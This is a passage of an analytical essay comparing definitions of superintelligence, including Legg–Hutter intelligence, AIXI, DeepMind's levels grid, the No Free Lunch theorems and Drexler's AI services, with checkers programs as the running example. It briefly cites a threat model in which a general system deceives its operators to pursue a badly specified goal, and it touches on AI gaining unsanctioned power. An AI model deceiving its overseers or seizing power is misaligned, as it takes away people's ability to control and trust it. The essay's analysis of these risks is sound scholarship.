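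A high score is not enough for superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. A third agent that scores 1 on tasks A, B and C and 0 on task D and checkers would total 0.5, which beats the generalist, yet it would fail completely at two of the five tasks. An average can hide such failures, especially on complex tasks, which carry little weight individually. Any single human profession would be negligible by the same arithmetic that makes checkers negligible. The definition therefore also needs the words "virtually all domains", which set a minimum standard across the range in addition to a high average.

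Bostrom compares the machine with people, not other machines. A generalist that played better than any human could lose every game to a specialized checkers program and still count as superintelligent at checkers. The toy generalist's Legg–Hutter score of 0.6 does not show whether it meets this standard, because the score includes no comparison with people. That comparison would require measuring people on the same tasks.

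### AIXI, the top of the scale

Hutter had already defined the agent with the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a possible account of its situation and giving each the weight 2^(−K(μ)). It revises these weights as observations and rewards come in. At every step, it works through the possible futures and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment, and calculating the possible futures would be infeasible anyway.

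Even AIXI would probably lose its first games to Chinook, because it would have to learn from rewards alone that it was playing a game, which moves were legal and what counted as winning. Genewein and colleagues explain that no other agent gets a higher weighted average reward across all environments, but a specialized algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests. AIXI is certain to come out ahead only as the set grows wider. They add that a fair comparison with a trained model would first give AIXI the same training data.

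Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as an upper limit. They place AGI, superintelligence and AIXI on one continuous scale, but do not say what score AGI or superintelligence would have, because they need only a large gap between the two. They also suggest that training a very large model to predict text from across the internet may be a rough, practical approximation to AIXI's method of prediction. Following AIXI's design would then mean adding planning. They describe the arguments for this as neither complete nor conclusive.

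### Google DeepMind's bar for superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues published their report in June 2026 and revised it that November. For practical purposes, they replace the score with their comparison between a machine and tens of thousands of experts working for ten years with 2010 technology. A group of 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 years of work, and the machine should need roughly one year.

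Genewein and colleagues chose large groups of people as the standard a superintelligence has to beat, partly to avoid an argument about what counts as one machine. A single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies of a program working in parallel, and comparing that with one person would make little sense. Bostrom had refused to count groups such as companies or the scientific community as superintelligences.

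The breadth requirement that rules out AlphaGo and AlphaFold also rules out Chinook. No amount of extra skill in one domain would be enough, because a system must meet the standard on nearly every task separately.

Checkers also shows why the definition has to say "virtually all" tasks and not "all". The 2007 solution is part of 2010 technology, so a group of experts with access to it would never have to lose a game. A machine could still be faster, or better at beating weak players, but it could not beat the group in a match. If the definition required victory at every task, checkers alone would make superintelligence impossible.

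Genewein and colleagues considered a different test, under which a system would be superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it made practically no difference to the results. They rejected this "human obsolescence" definition partly because it might be much harder to meet, since people could go on improving themselves with AI for a long time. They also objected that it encourages the mistaken belief that people would have nothing left to do, when people would still be needed to get results that people find worthwhile.

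They set the threshold for superintelligence far above AGI. A system that matched human experts across a broad set of tasks, without exceeding them, would fall between the two, though they concede that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence as well.

### The grid of performance and generality

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems on a grid of performance and generality. The rows show performance, or how well a system does compared with people who have the relevant skill. The two columns separate narrow systems, which handle a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The AI researcher François Chollet put the ability to learn new skills at the center of his own measure of intelligence.

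| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None required | Calculator software | People doing piecework through a website |
| 1: Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
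| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None; this would be superintelligence |

The general column describes the models of 2023. Level 4 was originally "Virtuoso", a name that some later papers still use.

Morris and colleagues list no checkers program, but the main ones are easy to place. Samuel estimated that his 1959 program could play a better-than-average game, which would put it at about Level 2 in the narrow column. Chinook had reached at least Level 4 by 1990, when it finished second to Marion Tinsley at the U.S. National Open. A program that plays from the 2007 solution belongs at Level 5, if "better than every human" can mean that no human can beat it. In half a century, checkers programs rose through nearly all the narrow levels without becoming any more general.

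Unlike the Legg–Hutter score, which takes an average, the grid sets a minimum. To reach a level in the general column, a system must perform at or above that level on most cognitive tasks. Excellent results on a few tasks cannot make up for failure on the rest, so the imaginary agent that scored 1 on three tasks and 0 on two would gain nothing from its higher total.

Morris and colleagues also use the grid to separate kinds of risk. They expect most of the danger from narrow systems, and from general ones below Level 3, to come from what people do with them, by accident or on purpose. They think the most extreme risks, such as a system that deceives its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, are most likely at Levels 4 and 5 of the general column. If they are right, it is hard to judge how dangerous a "superhuman" system is without also knowing how broad it is.

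The bottom right-hand cell sets a lower bar than Genewein and colleagues do. A system that beat every individual at a wide range of tasks would qualify for the cell, even if a large team of experts could still beat it. Genewein and colleagues also call AlphaGo superhuman, while Morris and colleagues place it one level lower, though they say their placements are approximate.

Morris and colleagues' treatment of calculators is harder to defend. A calculator beats everyone alive at arithmetic, yet their grid places it at Level 0, "No AI". They argue elsewhere that definitions should depend on what a system can do, not how it does it. By that principle, a calculator is a superhuman narrow system, and so is a checkers program that looks up most of its results in a table. Legg and Hutter are more consistent. They would accept a huge table of ready-made answers as intelligent if it succeeded in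 a very wide range of environments. In their view, the problem with a table of checkers positions is that it covers only checkers.

The grid is also limited by having only two columns. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure such systems, reports that *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) criticized the grid for treating generality as all or nothing. According to the survey, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. The criticism is fair, because AlphaZero plays three board games and Stockfish plays only chess, yet both sit in the same cell. The grid cannot show a program becoming slightly more general.

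Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong to the general column and what share of them a system must master. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 percent, since no person is good at everything either. They would keep adding new tasks to the test, so a pass would always be provisional. To fail a system, testers need only find things that people can typically do and it cannot.

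Somebody also has to decide when the levels or the tests should change. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of definitions of AGI, rates the grid highly for making breadth explicit, but finds no established procedure for revising it and notes that a company laboratory wrote it. Legg co-wrote the leading statements of this view (the 2007 paper, the grid and Google DeepMind's 2026 report), so their agreement is weaker evidence of a consensus than it looks.

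### A score that nobody can compute

No program can calculate the Legg–Hutter score, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, which need not also be a test. They compare their definition with that of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern that a program could exploit. Nobody can check for every such pattern, so in practice people run many checks. If they defined randomness by those checks, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

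Legg and Hutter suggested two ways to build a practical test. Testers could generate a large sample of random programs that each describe an environment, try the agent in each one and weight the results by program length. They could also replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that accounts for running time and can therefore be calculated. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test had already used such a measure to grade the difficulty of letter puzzles given to people. For example, the series a, d, g, j, whose next letter is m, has a complexity of 9. But the C-Test doesn't include an environment that reacts to what the test-taker does.

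Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition into a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and acknowledged that doing so was "not straightforward". Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the score literally, and that brute-force approximations to AIXI need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each small gain.

The reply about definitions works for clear cases, since we can tell that Deep Blue's score would be low without knowing it exactly. But the score doesn't help much in close cases, such as whether a particular general-purpose model is superintelligent, and people will argue about the close cases.

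### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter set the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealized computer on which all the programs run. Changing the machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other. This change hardly matters when measuring the complexity of long strings, but it affects the score a great deal, because each bit halves or doubles a weight.

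The toy case shows how easily the ranking can change. Suppose an engineer builds a new machine on which the one-bit program 0 runs checkers. Every other program from the old machine still works if a 1 is added to the front. Checkers now has a complexity of 1 bit, and the complexity of each of the other four tasks rises by one bit.

| Task | Old complexity | New complexity | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
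| A | 2 bits | 3 bits | 0.125 |
| B | 3 bits | 4 bits | 0.0625 |
| C | 3 bits | 4 bits | 0.0625 |
| D | 4 bits | 5 bits | 0.03125 |
| Checkers | 4 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 |

The champion now scores 0.5 and the generalist about 0.47, although neither has changed in any way.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the problem is general. Any program that a computer can run, including a checkers program or one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of weights. They put heavy weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent acts exactly as the favored program would, and gives no reward after the first departure. Under other weights, a given version of AIXI scores close to zero. They concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI, which Hutter had invented,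 is a "relative theory".

Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in 2007 that the ranking of agents could change with the machine, but they expected little effect on very capable agents as long as the machine was simple. The obvious remedy is to forbid strange machines, such as the one above with checkers built in, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their own proofs are unnatural. One could require that a short program translate between the new machine and a standard one, but somebody would still have to choose the standard. An earlier attempt to identify the most natural machines by how easily each could imitate the others failed because the calculation has no stable answer.

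Genewein and colleagues give the issue less weight. They note that the choice of machine is often considered irrelevant in the limit, allow that it may matter in practice, and suggest training systems on as much interesting data as possible. This may be good engineering advice, but it does not resolve the problem the theorem raises. The verdict on checkers still holds because of the 60 percent threshold in the toy case. A champion of one game can outscore a decent generalist only if that game outweighs everything else combined, and nobody would choose such weights except to make a point. But when two broad systems have different strengths, even a choice of machine that isn't meant to favor either could decide which scores higher.

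Genewein and colleagues also discuss the objection that most of the worlds in an average over all computable worlds have nothing to do with ours. They suggest that the set could include only tasks of current or future human interest. But AIXI would lose many of its guarantees if all other tasks were excluded, and merely giving them less weight would still involve assumptions about what people will want. It would also bring back the dependence on human judgment that Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid.

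### Human performance as a moving target

An IQ score compares a person with other people, but Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale because some machines might perform many orders of magnitude better than others, and because technology keeps changing. They suspected that humans, whose brains are fairly specialized, might not score especially well on it. Some critics go further and deny that human intelligence is general at all. Definitions that use people as the standard are easier to apply, but the standard changes as people acquire better tools.

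In checkers, whether a program is superhuman depends on which aids the person may use. A person with a pencil will eventually lose to Chinook, but a person with a copy of the 2007 solution never has to lose to any opponent. Morris and colleagues leave open which aids to allow. They suggest that the answer may depend on the task, and that a test of self-driving cars, for example, should perhaps use human drivers with modern safety aids as the comparison.

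If people could use any tool, no machine could count as superintelligent, because people could first build a superintelligence and then have it do the task. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by limiting people to the technology of 2010. They judge that ten years of work from that starting point would not be enough to build a superintelligence.

Limiting the experts to 2010 technology keeps the standard from changing as technology improves, but it also makes the comparison hypothetical. Nobody can have 20,000 experts work for ten years on each of a thousand problems without anything invented since 2010. People would have to estimate what such a group could achieve, and their estimates could differ enormously for an unsolved scientific problem. The standard is easiest to apply to systems that fall far short of it, such as Chinook and AlphaFold.

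### Uneven profiles

Real AI systems are good at some tasks and bad at others, and their strengths and weaknesses often differ from people's. Morris and colleagues saw this in the language models of 2023, which were competent at short essays and simple programming but below that level on most tasks. They asked developers to publish how each model's level varies across tasks. Genewein and colleagues expect performance to remain uneven as systems improve.

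A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), replaces the single rating with a profile of ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. It proposes testing systems on tasks kept private, giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and reporting the percentage of those adults each system outperforms in each faculty.

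A champion checkers program would have almost no profile. It could not follow the instructions for most of the tasks, and a single game would make up only a small part of problem solving. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work, however well it did in the others. But their method is a way to recognize AGI, not superintelligence. A representative sample of adults is unlikely to include anyone like Tinsley, and they say that even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need further scrutiny. Good tests are also scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

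Their approach also changes what counts as the system under test. They recommend testing a whole product together with its built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. A general-purpose model that came with Chinook inside would then get full credit for Chinook's play. They accept that this has odd implications, such as that people become more intelligent when given a calculator.

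Another response is to keep a single number but use one that drops sharply when any score is low. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines ten measures with a geometric mean, which multiplies scores where an ordinary average adds them. In the toy case, the generalist's five scores have a geometric mean of 0.6, while the champion's have a geometric mean of 0 because it scores 0 on at least one task. The agent that excelled at three tasks and failed at two also gets 0. This expresses the idea of dominance better than the Legg–Hutter sum does, but it is too strict when applied task by task, because a system that surpassed humanity at everything except writing limericks would also get 0.

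One of Chojecki's ten measures is generality, which he bases on the share of task families in which a system reaches a required standard. With a standard of 0.5, the generalist passes all five toy tasks and the champion passes one. At 0.7, the generalist passes none and the champion still passes one, so the champion, a checkers program, counts as more general. Counting domains therefore makes sense only after someone has set a standard for each.

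Uneven abilities are less of a problem for defining superintelligence than for measuring how close a system is to it. A system that exceeds people in virtually every domain qualifies even if its lead is small in one domain and vast in another. Below that threshold, Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to ranking minds on a single scale applies, and "closer to superintelligence" may not mean much. A program that plays perfect checkers but can do nothing else is clearly not superintelligent, because it fails in nearly every domain.

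## The view that specialised systems are the better aim

A champion checkers program is not a superintelligence because it lacks breadth, but some researchers doubt that breadth is the right aim. In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues argued in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that the field should build systems that specialize and give up AGI as its goal. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta, is a co-author.

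Goldfeder and colleagues start with human ability because most definitions of AGI treat it as the model of generality. Sometimes this means the range of things an ordinary educated person can do, such as planning, moving around and recognizing objects, and sometimes it means that people can train for anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They consider both ideas circular, because defining generality by what humans can do guarantees that humans are general. In their view, evolution specialized people for survival in the physical world. People find walking easier than chess because human survival depended on walking, but chess turned out to be much easier for computers. Some animals find their way by echolocation, which people cannot do at a high level.

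### Magnus Carlsen and the standard for being good at a game

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards. Writing a program that plays far better is no longer particularly difficult. They argue that if a lifetime of practice leaves the best human well below an ordinary computer, people cannot adapt to every task at a high level. On a podcast in December 2025, LeCun said that good chess requires a player to explore a large tree of moves quickly and remember it, and that people don't have enough memory, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

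Checkers supports this argument less well than chess does. The 2007 solution provides a standard independent of human play, because a perfect player never loses. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, was very good by that standard. He almost never lost, even against Chinook, which suggests that how far a machine outclasses the human champion depends on the game.

The Carlsen example also concerns how well people play, not how many things they can learn. Someone who plays chess poorly by a computer's standards can still go on to learn give-away checkers and French. To show that people are narrow, Goldfeder and colleagues need tasks that people can hardly learn at all. Echolocation is a better example, and so is statistical reasoning about many variables at once, where they think specialized machines could make up for human weaknesses.

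### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure an SAI by how fast it learns new tasks.

They arrived at this definition by requiring a goal to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and they found that existing definitions did not meet these requirements. They reject Legg and Hutter's as infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do nearly any cognitive task humans can. They call this inconsistent because a definition limited to human tasks is not general. They say OpenAI's definition, which refers to most economically valuable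 work, cannot be measured because the list of tests would never stop growing.

The first objection is weak, because the Legg–Hutter score ranks agents, and a ranking can be useful even if nobody can build an agent with the top score. The second is mostly a complaint about the word "general", and a machine that could do nearly everything people can do would be just as important whatever it was called.

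Chinook would not count as an SAI because it could not learn a second game. Samuel's program did learn, but only checkers. Goldfeder and colleagues want a machine that can become a champion at whatever people need next. Such a machine would have almost the range of abilities that Bostrom's definition requires, but it would not need to have them all at the same time.

Learning speed is also harder to measure than they suggest. An engineer could copy Chinook's databases onto a new machine, which would then play superb checkers without having learned anything. François Chollet's measure of intelligence, which they consider the closest to their own, deals with this by accounting for a system's prior knowledge and experience. If one system learns games in an hour and languages in a month, and another does the reverse, someone also has to decide how much each task counts before calling either faster.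 Legg and Hutter faced the same choice when they weighted environments.

Of the tasks beyond human ability, Goldfeder and colleagues include only those with "utility", but they do not define the word. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible meanings, and say that the choice hardly affects their argument. However, it greatly affects measurement, because it determines which of those tasks a tester should include.

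They do not prescribe a design, but they favor two methods. Self-supervised learning trains a system on unlabeled data by using structure in the data. A world model lets a system simulate the results of its actions and plan accordingly. They think the field has focused too much on models that produce text one piece at a time, because errors build up. If each piece has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, an answer of 100 pieces has a 37 percent chance of being free of errors. This calculation assumes that the model never notices and repairs a mistake.

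### The No Free Lunch theorems

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. According to these theorems, all learning algorithms do equally well on average over every possible problem. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no general-purpose method can be best at everything, so a definition of AGI that covers everything computable sets an impossible goal.

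Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with a breakfast example. Someone guesses on each of three mornings whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. Eight sequences are possible. The table below shows how many wrong guesses three simple methods make in each. All three guess T on the first day. After that, one always guesses T, one guesses the previous day's outcome, and one guesses the opposite of that outcome.

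| What happens | Always T | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Each method gets 12 of its 24 guesses wrong, the same as tossing a coin would on average. Any other method would also get 12 wrong, with every guess right in one sequence, every guess wrong in another, and a mix in the remaining six.

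The totals are equal because the table treats all eight sequences as equally likely, so two tasty breakfasts give no evidence about the third. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If instead the first bowl is equally likely to be good or bad, and each later bowl has a 90 percent chance of matching the one before, the "same as yesterday" method makes 0.7 mistakes on average over the three days (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1). "Always T" makes 1.5 and "opposite of yesterday" makes 2.3.

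Real problems have structure of this kind. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* shows that, when every problem in a set is equally likely, search algorithms tie if and only if shuffling the answers to any problem in the set always produces another problem in the set. If the values of all checkers positions were reassigned at random in this way, a side with three extra kings would be no more likely to be winning than a side with none. Igel and Toussaint think the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form such a set.

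In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues looked for shared structure in real data. They took tables of data about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged them as images, and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The tables contained no spatial patterns, but the networks still learned to make useful predictions about new cases. They also found that GPT-3, an early large language model, strongly favored simple number sequences over complex ones, and that even untrained language models had a similar preference. They concluded that one flexible learner with a preference for simple explanations can solve a wide range of real problems. Legg and Hutter had defended the same preference on principle, as Occam's razor.

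Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the theorems give no reason to treat all problems as equally likely. An algorithm does well when it suits the problems it is used on. But Wolpert warns that the fact that the real world has structure does not by itself show which algorithm to use. If the oatmeal alternated between good and bad, the "opposite of yesterday" method would predict best. Goldblum and colleagues supply some of the missing evidence by showing that one learner can do well on many tasks, but they do not show that it can beat the best specialist on each.

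Superintelligence does not require a learner that is best at every conceivable problem, which the theorems rule out. Bostrom defines it as a machine that greatly exceeds people in the domains that interest them, and people are subject to the same theorems. A machine can therefore beat people across all those domains and still be unable to predict random sequences.

### Limited resources and shared skills

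Goldfeder and colleagues also make an argument that does not rely on the theorems. A system has limited energy and computing power, and if it divides them among infinitely many tasks, each task gets practically nothing. For a finite list of tasks, the outcome depends on how much the tasks have in common.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that mastering any one of five tasks takes 100 units of computing. Sixty of those units go on abilities that all five tasks need, such as understanding instructions, and 40 go on the task itself. Five separate specialists would need 500 units, while one generalist would need 60 + (5 × 40) = 260. If the tasks shared nothing, the generalist would need 500 as well. But somebody with only 100 units would have to choose a specialist, because a generalist could not master all five tasks with so little computing. A generalist therefore saves computing for those who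 need many skills but wastes it for those who need only one.

Training a system on several tasks can also make it worse at some of them when the tasks compete for the same capacity. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold to show what concentrating on one problem can achieve. They say the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry, because a machine that did both would probably do each worse than a specialist.

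They allow an exception for a system that "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each task to a different part of itself. This is a large concession, because users could still give such a system any kind of task, and Bostrom's definition leaves open how a superintelligence works internally. So their argument is more about how engineers should build a broad system than about whether they should build one.

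They recommend Chinook's narrow focus, but not the Alberta team's reliance on expert knowledge in building it. They accept the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods which scale with computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. They expect that the builders of future protein-folding systems will need less and less knowledge of proteins, but will still benefit from training those systems on proteins alone.

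### General and universal intelligence

LeCun had already made the case more bluntly on the December 2025 podcast, where he called general intelligence "complete BS", arguing that the term really refers to human intelligence, which is specialized. Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent in the problems it learns from. He calls a system general if it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He compared such a system to a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. He described human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines.

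Goldfeder and colleagues replied that people have neither kind of intelligence. Like Legg and Hutter, they take universal intelligence to mean acting well in all computable environments, which nobody thinks people can do. As for Hassabis's kind, they doubt that the brain is approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, they argue, limits on memory, time and attention let people handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

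The forward search in the proof that solved checkers examined about 10¹⁴ positions. A person with unlimited paper could follow the same steps, but at one position per second the work would take about three million years. People can therefore solve checkers by hand in Hassabis's sense, which allows unlimited time and memory, but not in practice. His standard is also too loose, because the IBM computer that ran Samuel's program would meet it. With enough added memory and time, that computer could have run any other program, including one that learns, but nobody would call it a general intelligence.

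Hassabis's better argument was about invention. He found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess, science and the 747. People also invented checkers, then built the computers and wrote the programs that mastered it, so Chinook's skill is partly evidence of how broad human ability is. Human abilities, which include both aircraft design and game programming, are broad enough to serve as a standard for machines, although LeCun is right that human performance marks no natural limit.

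### Drexler's comprehensive services

A system could cover that whole range without being a single mind. K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed a large collection of AI services, each of which performs a limited task on request. Drexler was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. His main example is translation, but Chinook also fits the description well, since it takes a position and returns a move, and its task is then complete.

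The collection becomes general because one of its services is to develop new services. Suppose someone asks for an opponent at give-away checkers and no existing program plays it. The development service would work out what the person wanted, asking questions if necessary, then suggest a design, build and test the program, and upgrade it in response to complaints. No single program would need to be good at everything. Drexler called the scheme "comprehensive AI services", and explained in EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) that "comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in AGI.

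Drexler expected AI development itself to speed up in the same way:

1. Advances in AI will allow machines to take over or speed up any human task, little by little.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will speed up all of AI research.

The first step is an assumption, as Drexler says. If it holds, the result resembles Good's intelligence explosion, except that the improvement happens across a whole industry of tools, and no machine has to redesign itself.

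Safety was one of Drexler's main reasons for preferring services. A translation program does not need long-term goals or the ability to rewrite its own code, and engineers can test a finished product thoroughly before releasing it. Drexler argued that people would have little incentive to build a self-modifying general agent, because services could already do everything useful that such an agent could do.

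Drexler also objects that standard definitions of superintelligence confuse the ability to learn with competence. Machines often have one without the other, as Samuel's program and Chinook did. Even an ideal learning algorithm would need time and data for each new skill, so it would not be good at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues want the system itself to be able to learn, whereas Drexler would leave learning to the developers and their tools and ship products that do not change.

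Translation is also a narrow job that can require broad knowledge. Drexler notes that a translator might do better with deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. A checkers program gains nothing from any of these, and learning to fold proteins does little to help a machine fold laundry, so both examples make specialization look more natural than it often is. The best specialist translator might have to learn most of what a generalist knows.

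Drexler thought services could still do harm by helping people with bad intentions, powering addictive products, or making it easier to build a dangerous agent. He also wanted more research on preventing a network of services from starting to behave like an agent. He kept the basic idea after large language models arrived, and *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

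Erler and Müller also suggest that a world of specialists may not be stable. People might consult separate superhuman advisers on morals, money and health and weigh up the advice themselves, but AGI might soon follow. Drexler has to address this possibility because his model includes a service that develops AI. His answer depends on his claim about incentives, since anyone who wanted a general agent would by then have excellent tools for building one.

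### Capability and power

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects. They blame the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence for much of the confusion about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They think the debate should be about capability, meaning what a system can do, and power, meaning what it can bring about in the world, instead.

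Narayanan and Kapoor think human power comes more from tools than from intelligence. A modern engineer can do far more than a Stone Age hunter who had much the same brain. Comparing a machine with an unaided human mind therefore leaves out most of what makes people powerful, including AI itself. They expect people and organizations to stay in control, and more and more human work to consist of directing AI systems.

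Chinook was very good at checkers but had no power, and people and institutions decided at every stage what its skill led to. When it earned the right to play for the world title, the American and English federations refused to approve the match. It got to play only because the champion, Marion Tinsley, wanted the games and resigned his title.

A general system might be harder to contain. Skill at persuasion, strategy or earning money helps in persuading a federation, while skill at checkers does not. Capability is easy to separate from power in a narrow program, but much harder in a machine with the range Bostrom has in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is also compatible with his definition of superintelligence, which is based on performance alone, so a person can accept the definition and still deny that such a machine would take control.

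Their stronger argument is that benchmarks and exams track progress in AI methods but are poor predictors of economic impact. Narayanan makes a similar point in slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, writing that evaluating a model does not show whether the products built on it are useful. Chinook's title did not show what else its methods were good for, and a high score on a broader test may not show this either.

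A Carnegie Endowment summary of a podcast with Kapoor gives two objections to warnings of a catastrophe from AGI. The first is that AI systems at the time were not on track to become generally intelligent, but general-purpose models have since done well enough to weaken that forecast. The second is that even a very capable system has real-world power only if people and institutions choose to give it some. Better models do not refute this, though they may change what people choose.

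### Rejecting the concept or the aim

LeCun rejects the concept of general intelligence, which he says "makes absolutely no sense". Yet his own aim, SAI, is hardly more modest than AGI, since an SAI could learn to beat people at anything they do. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the concept of superintelligence, but they think the important question is who controls AI systems, however capable those systems become. Drexler accepts the concept and writes of "superintelligent-level" services. He objects only to the aim of putting all those abilities into one agent.

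An unbeatable checkers program is consistent with all three positions, but different evidence would count against each. A single model that matched the best specialists at their own tasks without specialized parts would undermine Goldfeder and colleagues' case. Drexler would have to reconsider if a general agent did something valuable that no combination of services could do. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to reconsider if an AI system acquired power that nobody had chosen to give it.

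The critics still use breadth as a test. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, and two days later Musk wrote that the singularity had begun. According to Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*, LeCun replied that current systems still cannot do some of the physical and practical tasks that a child learns naturally. His objection is consistent with his definition of an SAI, which must be able to learn any task that humans can do, and people make the same objection to a champion checkers program.

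## Whether the AI field is aiming at superintelligence

LeCun and other critics want the AI field to choose a different aim, which assumes that it already has one. People who call superintelligence a goal of AI research may mean any of four things:

- The founders of the field hoped for it.
- Leading companies say they are building it.
- AI researchers want it.
- Most AI research works toward it.

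A company can announce that it is aiming at superintelligence when few of its engineers share that aim, and a researcher who dislikes the idea can publish a method that brings it closer. The companies' statements are the easiest to confirm, but companies do not agree on what "superintelligence" means, and some stretch the term to cover specialized systems.

### The Dartmouth proposal

The field took its name from a summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) set out a plan for ten men to study the subject for two months. The plan was based on the conjecture that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The goal was to make machines use language, form concepts, solve "kinds of problems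 now reserved for humans" and improve themselves.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires abilities that are both broad and far above human level. The Dartmouth group's conjecture was just as broad, covering every feature of intelligence, but they wrote about simulating human abilities rather than exceeding them.

The Dartmouth proposal came closest to the idea of superintelligence in its discussion of self-improvement. It says that a "truly intelligent machine" would probably improve itself, and that some existing schemes for this deserved further study. The discussion takes up one short paragraph in a list of seven topics and does not cover where self-improvement might lead. I. J. Good later based the intelligence explosion on the same idea.

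A champion checkers program would have met one aim of the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, which was to have machines solve problems then reserved for humans, but it would not have helped them use language or form concepts. The proposal also described programming as a greater obstacle than the speed and memory of the machines. The history of checkers only partly supports that view. Chinook needed years of expert tuning, but the Alberta team also had to wait for faster computers before they could finish the proof that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

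The four men wrote the proposal to get a summer's work started, so it doesn't record all their hopes. Still, the proposal fits Bostrom's remark that most of the founders never considered what would come after human-level machines. Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine, but he was not one of the four. The founders' stated goal was closer to what people now call AGI than to superintelligence.

### What the companies say they are building

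OpenAI's stated mission is still for AGI to benefit all of humanity, but its leaders now also write about superintelligence. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and discuss what kind of world to build "as we look ahead to superintelligence". They also want limits on how far it exceeds people.

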